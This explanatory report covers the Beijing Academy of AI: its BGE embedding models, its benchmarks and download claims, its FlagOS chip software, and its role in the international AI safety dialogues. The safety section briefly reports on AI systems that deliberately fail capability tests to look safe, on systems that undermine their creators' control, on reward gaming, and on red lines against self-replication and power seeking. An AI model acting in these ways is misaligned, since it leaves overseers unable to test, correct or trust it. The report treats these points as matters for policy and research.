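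*C-Pack* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages of training. First, the model compresses damaged text into one embedding, from which a small decoder is trained to restore the original. The decoder is too weak to do this alone, so the embedding has to hold most of the meaning. The text for this stage came from WuDaoCorpora, the collection BAAI had built for Wudao. Second, the model trains on 100 million pairs of related Chinese texts, such as a title and its article. Third, it trains on about 838,000 higher-quality pairs, most of them labelled by hand.

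The second stage uses contrastive learning, as BAAI had done with pictures and captions in Wenlan. For a question *q* and its matching passage *p*, the loss is

loss = −log [ e^(s(q,p)/τ) ÷ Σ e^(s(q,p′)/τ) ],

where the sum covers the matching passage and all the wrong ones. The similarity *s* comes from multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The constant τ is small and exaggerates differences in similarity.

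Suppose τ is 0.1 and a question has a similarity of 0.8 with its answer, 0.6 with one wrong passage and 0.3 with another. The fraction in brackets is then e^8 ÷ (e^8 + e^6 + e^3), or about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. Training reduces the loss by raising the question's similarity with its answer and lowering its similarity with the wrong passages. It lowers the 0.6 more than the 0.3 because e^6 adds more to the sum than e^3.

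Every other pair in the same training batch supplies a wrong passage, so none have to be collected separately. BAAI used batches of up to 19,200 pairs. If all 19,199 wrong passages had a similarity of 0.3, the fraction would fall below 1 per cent, even though the right passage still had a much higher similarity. A large batch therefore trains the model to make finer distinctions. When the team raised the batch size from 256 to 19,200, the average retrieval score rose from 57.3 to 63.9.

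The large BGE model averaged 64.0 on C-MTEB, a set of 35 Chinese datasets, compared with 58.8 for the multilingual version of Microsoft's E5 and 53.0 for OpenAI's Ada-002. But BAAI compiled C-MTEB itself, and the labelled training pairs came partly from public datasets that C-MTEB also draws on. Before the third stage of training, which used those pairs, BGE averaged 59.0, almost level with E5. On MTEB, an established English benchmark, BGE led the next best model by only 1.1 points.

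### Three ways of searching in one model

BAAI's best-known embedding model is BGE-M3, which Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *M3-Embedding*, designed for more than 100 languages and for texts of up to 8,192 tokens. It can compare a query with a passage in three ways:

- Dense retrieval compares one embedding for the whole query with one for the whole passage. It can match "car" with "automobile", but a single name may get lost in a long text.
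- Sparse retrieval gives each token a weight for its importance. For every token that occurs in both texts, it multiplies the two weights, then adds up the results. This works well for exact names and codes but misses synonyms.
- Multi-vector retrieval keeps a separate embedding for every token. It finds the closest passage token for each query token and averages the similarities. This is more precise but so expensive that the team used it only to reorder the top 200 results.

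A search can combine all three:

score = w₁ × dense + w₂ × sparse + w₃ × multi-vector.

For ordinary passages, the team weighted the three scores 1, 0.3 and 1. A hypothetical passage that scores 0.70, 0.10 and 0.60 then totals 1.33. One that scores 0.66, 0.30 and 0.62 totals 1.37 and ranks higher, mainly because it shares more of the important words with the query. For long documents, the team gave sparse retrieval half of the total weight.

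Training one model for all three methods is difficult because their training goals can conflict. The team therefore trained each method to match the combined score of all three. On MIRACL, a search benchmark in 18 languages, this raised the sparse score from 36.7 to 53.9 and the other two by about a point or less.

The table gives the main results of Chen and colleagues. Scores on MIRACL and MLDR are higher when a model places the right texts nearer the top of its first ten results. Scores on MKQA depend on whether the first 100 results include an answer.

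| Method | MIRACL (18 languages) | MKQA (25 languages to English) | MLDR (long documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 31.9 | 39.9 | 53.6 |
| Multilingual E5, large | 66.6 | 70.9 | 34.2 |
| E5-Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 63.4 | 70.1 | 42.6 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 54.9 | 69.5 | – |
| BGE-M3, dense only | 69.2 | 75.1 | 52.5 |
| BGE-M3, sparse only | 53.9 | 45.3 | 62.2 |
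| BGE-M3, all three | 71.5 | 75.5 | 65.0 |

BM25, a 1990s formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, beat BGE-M3's dense retrieval on long documents, which is a good argument for combining methods. Sparse retrieval did badly on MKQA, where the query and the passage are in different languages and share few words.

Some of these tests favoured BGE-M3. The team made MLDR from the same sources as the model's long training documents. When it left those documents out of the last stage of training, the model's dense retrieval score on MLDR fell from 52.5 to 41.2. The model's MTEB leaderboard page, *BAAI/bge-m3*, lists 26 benchmark tasks, counting variants and translations, that overlap with its training data. They include MIRACL but not MKQA.

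On MKQA, BGE-M3's gains were largest in languages that other developers had neglected. For questions in Khmer, it found an answer 69 per cent of the time, twice as often as any rival. In Dutch, E5-Mistral was slightly ahead.

### Current use and newer rivals

Developers share most open models through the website Hugging Face, which shows each model's downloads over the previous 30 days. In May 2026 the models in BAAI's *BGE* collection had about 74 million downloads in total, including 22.6 million for a small English model, 16.9 million for BGE-M3 and 11.5 million for a large English model. By July BGE-M3's 30-day figure had risen to 35.2 million, more than twice that of the rival nomic-embed-text-v1.5, according to *Embedding*, a list of models by the Hugging Face user Huggngfaecbro.

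These popular models all date from 2023 and early 2024. BAAI's newer models have few users. A 2025 model for searching computer code had about 11,000 downloads in the same month, and one for queries that need reasoning had 154.

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface, ranked BGE-M3 sixth among embedding models in September 2026, with 21.6 million requests. The models ahead of it included OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Small with 152 million, Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding 8B with 68.7 million, and Google's Gemini Embedding 2 with 46 million. In June, OpenRouter's users processed 10.2 billion tokens a week with BGE-M3 at one cent per million tokens, which comes to only about 100 dollars a week.

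OpenRouter probably understates BGE-M3's market share, because anyone can run the model on their own computer without paying a service. On its *bge-m3* page, NVIDIA tells users of its hosted version to move to another model, while Microsoft featured BGE-M3 in 2026 among older models that had stayed relevant.

Users can stay with an old embedding model for years because the lists of numbers it produces are not comparable with those from another model. A company that changes models has to convert all its stored passages again. theCUBE Research found the same pattern across Hugging Face, where downloads concentrate on small, older models that companies have built into working systems. Only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked in 2026.

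### The claim of 47 million downloads

At its June 2024 conference, BAAI announced that users had downloaded its open models more than 47 million times. Jiang described these as large language models and compared the number with 1.2 million downloads for Meta's Llama 3. The comparison suggested that BAAI's language models were about 40 times as popular as Meta's best.

The 47 million downloads covered all of BAAI's open models. Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024), which closely follows BAAI's own account, gives a total of 47.55 million without a breakdown. But Xiao and colleagues reported more than 20 million downloads for BGE by April 2024, so embedding models accounted for at least two-fifths of the total, and probably more. The download periods also differed, since Meta had released Llama 3 only eight weeks earlier, while BAAI had been publishing models for years.

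A fairer comparison would compare all of BAAI's models with all of Meta's. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025), using figures from October 2025, ranks Meta second and BAAI eleventh. BAAI was still the most downloaded Chinese organisation and the most downloaded non-profit. The article's percentages imply about 800 million downloads for BAAI, or nearly 2 per cent of all downloads on the site. Llama accounted for only 9 per cent of Meta's downloads, while almost half came from RoBERTa, a small text model from 2019.

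Download counts are also weaker evidence of use than they seem. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says the site counts requests for certain files on its servers. Loading a model in a program can raise the count, so a system that starts a fresh copy every hour could add 24 downloads a day. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* confirms that the standard figures count repeated downloads by the same user separately.

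*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the site's internal records and counts each user at most once a day per model, which gives 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025. The raw total five weeks later was 45.4 billion, about 20 times as many. If BAAI's models are typical, counting its 800 million downloads the same way would give about 40 million.

Longpre and colleagues also ranked developers by downloads of models less than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses. BAAI is not in their top ten, either for all years or for the year to August 2025. This method undercounts use of BGE, which people have good reasons to keep using for more than a year. Hugging Face's figures also miss many of the people most likely to use a Chinese model, because the site is blocked in China.

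Even so, BGE is the best evidence of BAAI's influence abroad. Developers chose it over free alternatives, and Synced lists Amazon, Microsoft and Tencent among the cloud companies that offered it to their customers. Its downloads show that BAAI made a useful part for other people's systems, at a cost many university groups could have met, but they don't measure BAAI's ability to build large language models.

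### FlagEval as a judge of other people's models

BAAI launched FlagEval, its service for testing models, in 2023. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) singles it out for separating capabilities, tasks and metrics. A tester might choose a capability such as understanding text, a task such as answering questions about a passage, and a metric such as accuracy. The same task can also measure other things, such as whether the model still answers correctly when the question contains spelling mistakes. Developers can submit their models, and trained people grade answers to open questions that a program cannot mark.

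FlagEval first tested mainly language models but by 2024 also covered pictures, sound and video. BAAI released the software for much of this work as *FlagEvalMM* (2025). It runs each model separately from the scoring program because different models often need conflicting versions of the same supporting software. It tests how well models understand and generate pictures and video, though according to the paper, automatic scores for generated material still differ a good deal from human judgement.

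*FlagEval Findings Report* (Qin, Yue and colleagues, 2025) evaluates reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, using text and picture questions that a program could mark. Automatic marking leaves less room for a tester's preferences than human grading does, although someone still has to choose the questions.

FlagEval has many partners. BAAI and Peking University developed a test for invented facts in dialogue, which contains 140,000 responses. BAAI also developed a method for judging generated video with the Communication University of China, published leaderboards with Hugging Face, and supplied data and models to Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. These partnerships do not show how many developers rely on the results. There is clearer evidence of use for C-MTEB, the embedding benchmark, which had received more than 100 submissions by April 2024.

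BAAI bases its claim to be "neutral" on its non-profit status. It has no chatbot subscriptions to sell, so it gains little if one company's model beats another's. It also stopped training large general language models in about 2024, which removed the most direct conflict of interest. Other researchers can run its published software to check a surprising result.

But BAAI still builds models for pictures, video and robots, and it competes for public money and reputation. At its 2024 conference it advertised its small Bunny model as having 87 per cent of the multimodal performance of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's president, and Lin Yonghua, its chief engineer, both contributed to the 2025 FlagEval report, so the people responsible for BAAI's own models also help judge those of others.

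Outside developers can't train on FlagEval's secret questions, but BAAI's own model teams work in the same institute as the people who write them. Test questions can get into training data without deliberate cheating. In 2023 a complete set got into Aquila2's training data by accident, and BAAI's routine checks missed it. FlagEval is a reasonable way to compare models that BAAI had no part in making, but for BAAI's own models, results from an outside tester are more trustworthy.

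### Why software for Nvidia chips does not run on others

The third group of tools began as FlagOpen, which BAAI launched in 2023 to bring together its open software, including FlagAI, a toolkit for training and running models. In June 2024 it added FlagOS, software that lets the same model run on chips from different makers. CCTV's *China-AI Open-source System/Release* (2026) reported the release of version 2.0 in Beijing on 27 March 2026. US export controls have made such software more important because Chinese developers cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips.

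A large model performs a long series of standard calculations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Programmers call each type an *operator*. A model's program, usually written with PyTorch, only names the operator. PyTorch then looks up the version for the chip in use, which runs a small program called a *kernel* to do the arithmetic.

Most kernels for Nvidia chips use CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system. Its compiler turns code into instructions that other companies' chips cannot run. Nvidia's engineers have also spent years tuning kernels to the way its chips store data and divide up work.

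Huawei's Ascend chips have their own counterpart to CUDA, called CANN. *Ascend to Science* (2026) explains that an Ascend programmer has to specify much more exactly than a CUDA programmer where each step runs and how data moves between the chip's memories. A kernel translated line by line from CUDA therefore often needs a new structure to run fast.

Writing operators for each chip takes a lot of work. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025) describes how Meta used a language model to write PyTorch operators for the AI chips it designs. The system produced 481 operators that passed all their tests, 84.7 per cent of those it attempted. If 12 chip-makers each needed 500 operators, they would have to write and maintain 6,000 kernels between them.

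### A common library in Triton

BAAI's solution is to write each operator once in Triton, an open language from 2019 that compilers can translate for many chips. The programmer describes what to do with a block of numbers, and the compiler works out most of the details for the chip.

*TritonBench* (2025) gives the addition of two lists as an example. Suppose each list has 1,000 numbers and the block size is 256. Triton starts four copies of the kernel, and each copy does the following:

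1. It works out which positions it is responsible for. The last copy gets 768 to 1,023.
2. It blocks out positions beyond the end of the list, in this case the last 24.
3. It loads the remaining numbers from both lists, adds them and stores the results.

This code doesn't refer to any particular make of chip. With a common library, the 12 chip-makers in the earlier example would need 500 kernels and 12 compilers instead of 6,000 kernels.

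The FlagOS documentation lists four main components:

| Component | Function |
|---|---|
| FlagGems | The library of operators, written in Triton |
| FlagTree | The compiler that turns Triton code into instructions for each chip |
| FlagCX | Moves data between chips, including chips from different makers |
| FlagScale | Divides the training or running of a large model among many chips |

In June 2024, FlagGems had 66 of the 127 operators BAAI considered necessary, and BAAI planned to finish the rest that year. A generator produced 31 of the 66 from short descriptions, because those operators apply the same simple step to every number. FlagOS has plug-ins for programs such as vLLM, which many companies use to run language models, so developers can change chips without changing all their software.

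### Which chips work, and how fast

FlagTree supports chips from more than a dozen Chinese companies, including Moore Threads, MetaX, Hygon, Iluvatar, Enflame and Alibaba's T-Head, as well as Nvidia and AMD. The current branch, which uses Triton 3.6, covers most of them. Huawei's Ascend is on a separate branch with Triton 3.5, and Cambricon's chips are on one with Triton 3.2. Code that uses Triton's newest features may therefore not run on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, two of China's best-known chipmakers.

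Chip support also varies by model. Featherless' *Qwen3.8 27B BF16 tsingmicro FlagOS* lists 11 makes of chip for a version of Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model. The FlagOS team had covered four Chinese chips for Zhipu's much larger GLM-5.2 in June 2026. These releases are for running finished models, which is easier than training new ones.

The FlagOS team had versions of DeepSeek V4 ready for eight hardware platforms on the day the model was released. DeepSeek had stored the model's 1.6 trillion parameters in a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, a format mainly for Nvidia's newest chips. Most of the Chinese chips needed 16-bit numbers. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 3.2 terabytes, at least twice as much as in the original. A user therefore needs more chips, and the model may write more slowly, because the chips have to read parameters from memory for every token.

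It is less clear how much speed the Triton kernels themselves lose. According to FlagGems' project description, Triton's performance is comparable to CUDA's, but this depends heavily on the compiler for each chip. *ML-Triton, A Multi-Level Compilation and Language Extension to Triton GPU Programming* (2025) reports that Triton code for matrix multiplication on an Intel chip reached 94 to 96 per cent of the speed of Intel's hand-tuned library. This is encouraging, because matrix multiplication takes up much of a language model's computing time. But it is also the operator that engineers tune most carefully, and the compiler had been adapted to Intel's chips, so the loss on a less mature Chinese chip could be much larger.

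Mixing chips in one training run slows it further. BAAI said in 2024 that FlagScale reached more than 85 per cent of the best possible speed on mixed clusters. If the kernels ran at 95 per cent of full speed, the combined result would be about 81 per cent of the best possible speed. That would be a worthwhile trade-off for a developer with several kinds of chips and no way to buy more of one kind.

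Synced also reported that FlagScale ran on 1,024 Chinese chips for more than 40 days to train a "trillion-parameter" model with eight experts of 16 billion parameters each. Those experts total only 128 billion parameters, so the label is wrong. The description fits AquilaMoE, which had far fewer than a trillion parameters. Still, 40 days of stable training on Chinese chips tests the software better than a short demonstration.

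### Who uses FlagOS

BAAI said that by June 2024 FlagOS had supported more than 50 teams and managed more than 4,600 AI chips of eight types. FlagOS includes the software that manages Jiuding, BAAI's own computing platform, so some of these teams may have been working on BAAI's machines. It would be stronger evidence of adoption if a company installed FlagOS in its own data centre, because the company would have chosen it over the chip-maker's software.

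Outside interest has grown since. Kosmo carried an announcement of a FlagOS developer contest running from January to June 2026, with 20 tasks based on FlagGems. Meta's engineers cite FlagGems in *Triton for MTIA* (2026), a paper on using Triton with the company's own chips, though the citation doesn't show that they used the library.

Getting FlagOS adopted is harder than getting BGE adopted. A single developer can try an embedding model in an afternoon, but a common chip library works only if competing chip-makers keep adapting their compilers to it. BAAI is well placed to ask them to do this because it is a non-profit that sells no chips. But each maker still has a reason to put its best engineers on its own software, as Huawei does with CANN, because customers who depend on that software are less likely to leave.

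Language models may also make a hand-written library less necessary. Meta's system wrote correct operators, but the project did not try to make them fast. If language models also learn to write fast kernels for any chip, a chip-maker could produce its own library cheaply. BAAI has prepared for this with KernelGenBench, a part of FlagOS that tests how well AI systems write 210 operators for six hardware platforms. Chip-makers would still need a shared way to check that the kernels are correct.

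## Beijing AI Principles and the international safety dialogues

BAAI has also brought Chinese and foreign researchers together to discuss the dangers of AI. In 2019 it released the Beijing AI Principles, an early Chinese set of ethical principles for AI. In March 2024 it co-hosted a meeting in Beijing at which 24 scientists, policy experts and executives agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Some of the red lines' wording reappears in a later Chinese proposal, but there is little evidence that the agreement changed any law or company's behaviour. BAAI's part in the talks has shrunk since 2025.

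### Fifteen principles without enforcement

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who studies brain-inspired AI, ran BAAI's centre for AI ethics and safety and led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. BAAI released them on 25 May 2019, and Peking University, Tsinghua University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed them the same day. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) also lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as endorsers. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) instead attributes the endorsement to an industry league that included these firms, which commits each firm to less than signing individually would.

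Most of the 15 principles cover the usual subjects of such codes, including fairness, privacy, informed consent and jobs. More unusually, the principles call on developers to keep improving the "controllability" of their systems, and on organisations to cooperate across borders to avoid a "malicious AI race". They also call for continuous research into the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, and of superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities.

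This was early for China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says that only a small group of Chinese scientists worried about catastrophic AI risks in the late 2010s, and that such concerns made their first significant appearance in Chinese policy in 2021.

The principles created no body to monitor developers, no procedure for complaints and no penalties. Even the clause on superintelligence only encourages research, so a company could build such a system without breaking any rule. The principles left more specific guidelines for later. DigiChina called them "still vague" in January 2020, but thought BAAI's ties to government, universities and industry might help put them into practice and eventually into regulation.

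In 2021 the science ministry published ethical norms with a much firmer demand, that AI always remain under human control. Zeng sits on the national committee that issued the norms, so BAAI's principles may have had some influence. But the idea had other advocates, including Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. By 2019 she had led work on a separate set of principles, which also included the idea that AI should be safe and controllable.

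Zeng later built institutions outside BAAI, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works much like a safety institute for the city. Zeng signed the international statements of 2023 and 2024 for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. As with the Wudao researchers, BAAI gave Zeng an early platform, but Zeng's main work continued elsewhere.

### The BAAI Conference as a meeting place

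BAAI's annual conference became its most visible contribution to the safety debate in June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. A vice-minister of science and a deputy mayor spoke at the opening, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. Speakers from Meta, DeepMind, Anthropic and other foreign companies also took part, some of them online. Synced (2023) lists four winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, among the participants: Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Joseph Sifakis and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua.

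On 10 June the conference held a forum on AI safety and alignment. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. According to Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), the programme included OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's first speech to a Chinese audience, a conversation between Yao and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and a closing talk by Hinton.

Altman, who ran OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, told the audience by video that the stakes for global cooperation "have never been higher". Altman added that China should have a key role in shaping safety rules for powerful new systems, according to Li's *OpenAI CEO*. Russell argued that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not understand the world and so were not really answering questions. Russell was most concerned about the seemingly unconstrained competition among technology companies, according to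 Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023).

Speakers at the forum did not have to negotiate or sign anything, but the head of a leading American lab, some of the best-known critics of the race to build AI, and Chinese scientists and officials all appeared on the same programme.

The US and UK set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, in late 2023. On a panel at the June 2024 conference in Beijing, comments by Max Tegmark of MIT led several Chinese panellists to say they would welcome a Chinese counterpart. Until then, Singer and colleagues write, there had been no immediate sign that China might create one.

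The city continued to support the conference after the US added BAAI to its Entity List in March 2025. Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, spoke at the opening that June, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025).

By June 2026 the meeting was drawing more than 10,000 people on site and over 5 million viewers online, according to BAAI's announcement on Barchart, *Unprecedented Global Momentum* (2026). Safety was now one theme among many. Liu (2026), in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, counted 25 seminars, on subjects including agents, robots and AI that improves itself.

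The two main guests both addressed safety. Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, spoke in person about the security of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Diffie wanted developers to confine agents more strictly and to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program behaves as specified. Andrew Barto spoke by video about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying to maximize a score. Barto warned about badly specified scores, according to HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026). If the score does not capture what people want, the system can score highly while doing something nobody intended.

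### The Beijing dialogue of March 2024

BAAI's most important safety meeting was smaller and closed to the public. It was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that Yao, Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua and the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio had started in October 2023. The first dialogue took place near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, signed the dialogue's closing statement.

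The second dialogue took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at a hotel by Beijing's Summer Palace. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American research non-profit FAR.AI, hosted it in collaboration with BAAI. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants compared research plans and possible regulations on the first day and drew up a joint statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the model developer 01.AI. FAR.AI wrote that the officials were enthusiastic, but did not name them. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* described their presence as a tacit endorsement.

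*AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, counted 24 signatories. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks from AI*, on the dialogues' site, lists signatories including Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Russell, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi. Three people signed for BAAI: Zhang Hongjiang, chairman Huang Tiejun and director Wang Zhongyuan.

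Two signatories, Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance, came from Chinese companies that were training large language models. Nobody signed for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta, the companies most likely to reach the red lines first.

### The five red lines

The text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets these limits:

- **Replication and improvement.** A system must not be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people explicitly approve and help. This also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
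- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
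- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

Most of these limits apply to what a system is able to do, so a model that could attack a bank on its own would violate one even if it had never done so. The exception is the limit on power seeking, which applies to what a system actually does.

The limit on deception protects the tests for the other limits. If a model deliberately failed a test of whether it could break into computers, the laboratory would record a safe result for a dangerous system, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

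The words "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are imprecise. For example, a model that finds published chemistry papers faster than a search engine gives a weapons designer some help, but the statement gives no way to decide whether that help is substantial. The signatories knew this and wanted researchers to turn the red lines into practical tests before there was a real risk of a system crossing them.

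### How enforcement would work

The signatories proposed a chain of national and international checks. Suppose a company in country A wants to train a very large model and sell it in country B. Under their plan:

1. The company registers the training run with its own government, because the run exceeds a set level of computing power or capability. The government then knows about the model and has the means to stop its distribution.
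2. Country A's regulator applies rules that match an agreed global standard.
3. The company has to show that the model will not cross a red line. It can use thorough tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proof.
4. International auditors check whether country A's rules meet the global standard. If they do not, the company loses access to markets abroad.

The audit in step 4 examines a country's regulations, so weak rules in country A would hurt all its AI exporters, including careful ones. This gives companies a reason to ask their own government for better rules.

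The plan depends on agreement between the largest markets, because a company that can earn enough at home in the United States or China has less to fear from losing customers abroad. The signatories called for multilateral institutions with enforcement powers, but did not name an auditor, a registration threshold or a deadline. Open-weight models are another difficulty, because once a developer has published the parameters, people in other countries can copy them without buying anything. This affects BAAI directly, since publishing models is a large part of its work.

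The signatories' most concrete demand was that AI developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. BAAI develops AI with public money, so its leaders had signed a target that applied to their own institute.

### The later dialogues

| Meeting | Hosts | BAAI's part | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | The four founders | Zhang Hongjiang signed | Need for global cooperation |
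| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, with BAAI | Co-host; Zhang, Huang and Wang signed | Red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, with the Berggruen Institute | Zhang and Wang signed | Emergency plans and proof of safety |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | No signatory | Deception by AI systems |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, with Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative | Not a host | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

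The participants developed the Beijing ideas further in Venice. According to Gardels in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they made the red lines the standard that developers should prove they meet. They also called for research on verification, so that one country could check another's safety claims.

In Shanghai the signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. By London, systems were also approaching the cyberattack limit. The London statement, which appears in full in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), describes frontier systems that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Its signatories expected that within a year, groups with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states.

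The Beijing limit covers attacks that an AI system carries out on its own, so an attack directed by a person does not cross it. But a system that can do most of the technical work is close to the limit. The London signatories wanted governments and developers to write testing requirements into a legal agreement instead of relying on voluntary promises. They also noted that releasing an open-weight model is irreversible, and suggested removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data beforehand.

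### BAAI in China's safety network

In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, alongside an international AI summit in Paris. CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. By June 2025, Singer and colleagues had found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, which they describe as the centre of the network.

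CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself, although some members did. Singer and colleagues list BAAI among three members that have done substantial work on safety evaluations. Between them, the three test for output that China considers harmful to its national image and for dangerous abilities, such as advising users on how to make chemical weapons. The quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. BAAI has also worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

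BAAI's technical safety research is much less prominent than its meetings. At the 2026 conference it presented a software agent that looks for harmful proteins and combines computer simulation with laboratory checks. HyperAI Super Neural gives an accuracy score for BAAI's heart-scan agent but not for this one. Such a tool could help screen orders for dangerous biological material, but one that is good at finding harmful proteins could also help someone make them. The London signatories warned that defensive biological research should not advance offensive capabilities as a by-product.

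Wang's research report at the same conference covered foundation models, agents, and the software and hardware that support them, but did not include safety as a main area. BAAI may do safety work within each area, but it did not present safety as taking up a third of its budget.

### What the meetings changed

The clearest trace of the Beijing dialogue is in the proposal CnAISDA presented at its launch. The signatories in Beijing had wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Eleven months later, CnAISDA proposed that the international community be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version is even closer, because the word it uses for "proliferation" (分发) literally means "distribution". Both texts link this power to knowledge of the most advanced systems, and CnAISDA's also includes scientific agreement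 on red lines.

The same people probably brought the wording from one document to the other. Yao, Zeng, Fu and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, all signed in Beijing and helped build CnAISDA. But the proposal is not binding, and it omits the Beijing demands that would burden companies most, such as mandatory registration and the loss of foreign markets.

Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a source in making policy, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, FAR.AI's account of the Venice meeting. Zhang did not name a policy and, as a co-founder of the dialogues, has an interest in their having been influential.

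Chinese policy moved in the direction the signatories wanted. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI that covered technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged the risk of losing control of AI systems. The dialogues are one of many possible influences, which also include the Bletchley summit, Chinese research on dangerous model behaviour and the rapid progress of the models themselves.

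The evidence on companies is similar. Zhipu's chief executive signed the red lines in March 2024, and in May the company joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to set risk thresholds and to act if a model reached them. 01.AI, whose founder had met the scientists in Beijing, joined in 2025. But MiniMax, which had nobody among the Beijing signatories, joined at the same time, so companies evidently had other reasons to join. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later made separate commitments through an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry.

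The dialogue also came too late to have shaped the first safety policies at American labs. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023 that treated a model's ability to copy itself or act without human help as a danger. Concordia AI reported that in July 2024 an official at a state-linked Chinese institute described a safety benchmark as a test of "red lines or bottom lines". The phrase alone is weak evidence of the dialogue's influence, because Chinese officials use "red line" for all kinds of limits.

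Three of BAAI's leaders, including Wang, signed the Beijing red lines, which allow AI to improve itself only with explicit human approval. At the June 2026 conference, Wang joined a panel that discussed self-improving AI, among other subjects. BAAI reported that the panel agreed such systems might become a catalyst for further advances in AI. This did not contradict the red line, but BAAI's announcement presented self-improvement as an opportunity and did not mention the need for human approval.

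### Image and the lack of other channels

Critics can argue that such meetings mainly make China look responsible while its companies continue as before. Singer and colleagues lend some support to this view. They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to join global discussions, and they had seen little effect on domestic safety rules. CnAISDA's name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

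BAAI has also used the talks to defend its reputation. When the United States added it to its Entity List in March 2025, BAAI replied that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

The scientists can be sincere even if their government cares about its image. Yao told a conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing about it, an awkward message for a country that wants to spread AI through its economy. Official interest in looking responsible may have helped scientists like Yao by giving them a reason to meet foreign colleagues and access to officials afterwards. Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA partly as a success for people who had long warned about catastrophic risks.

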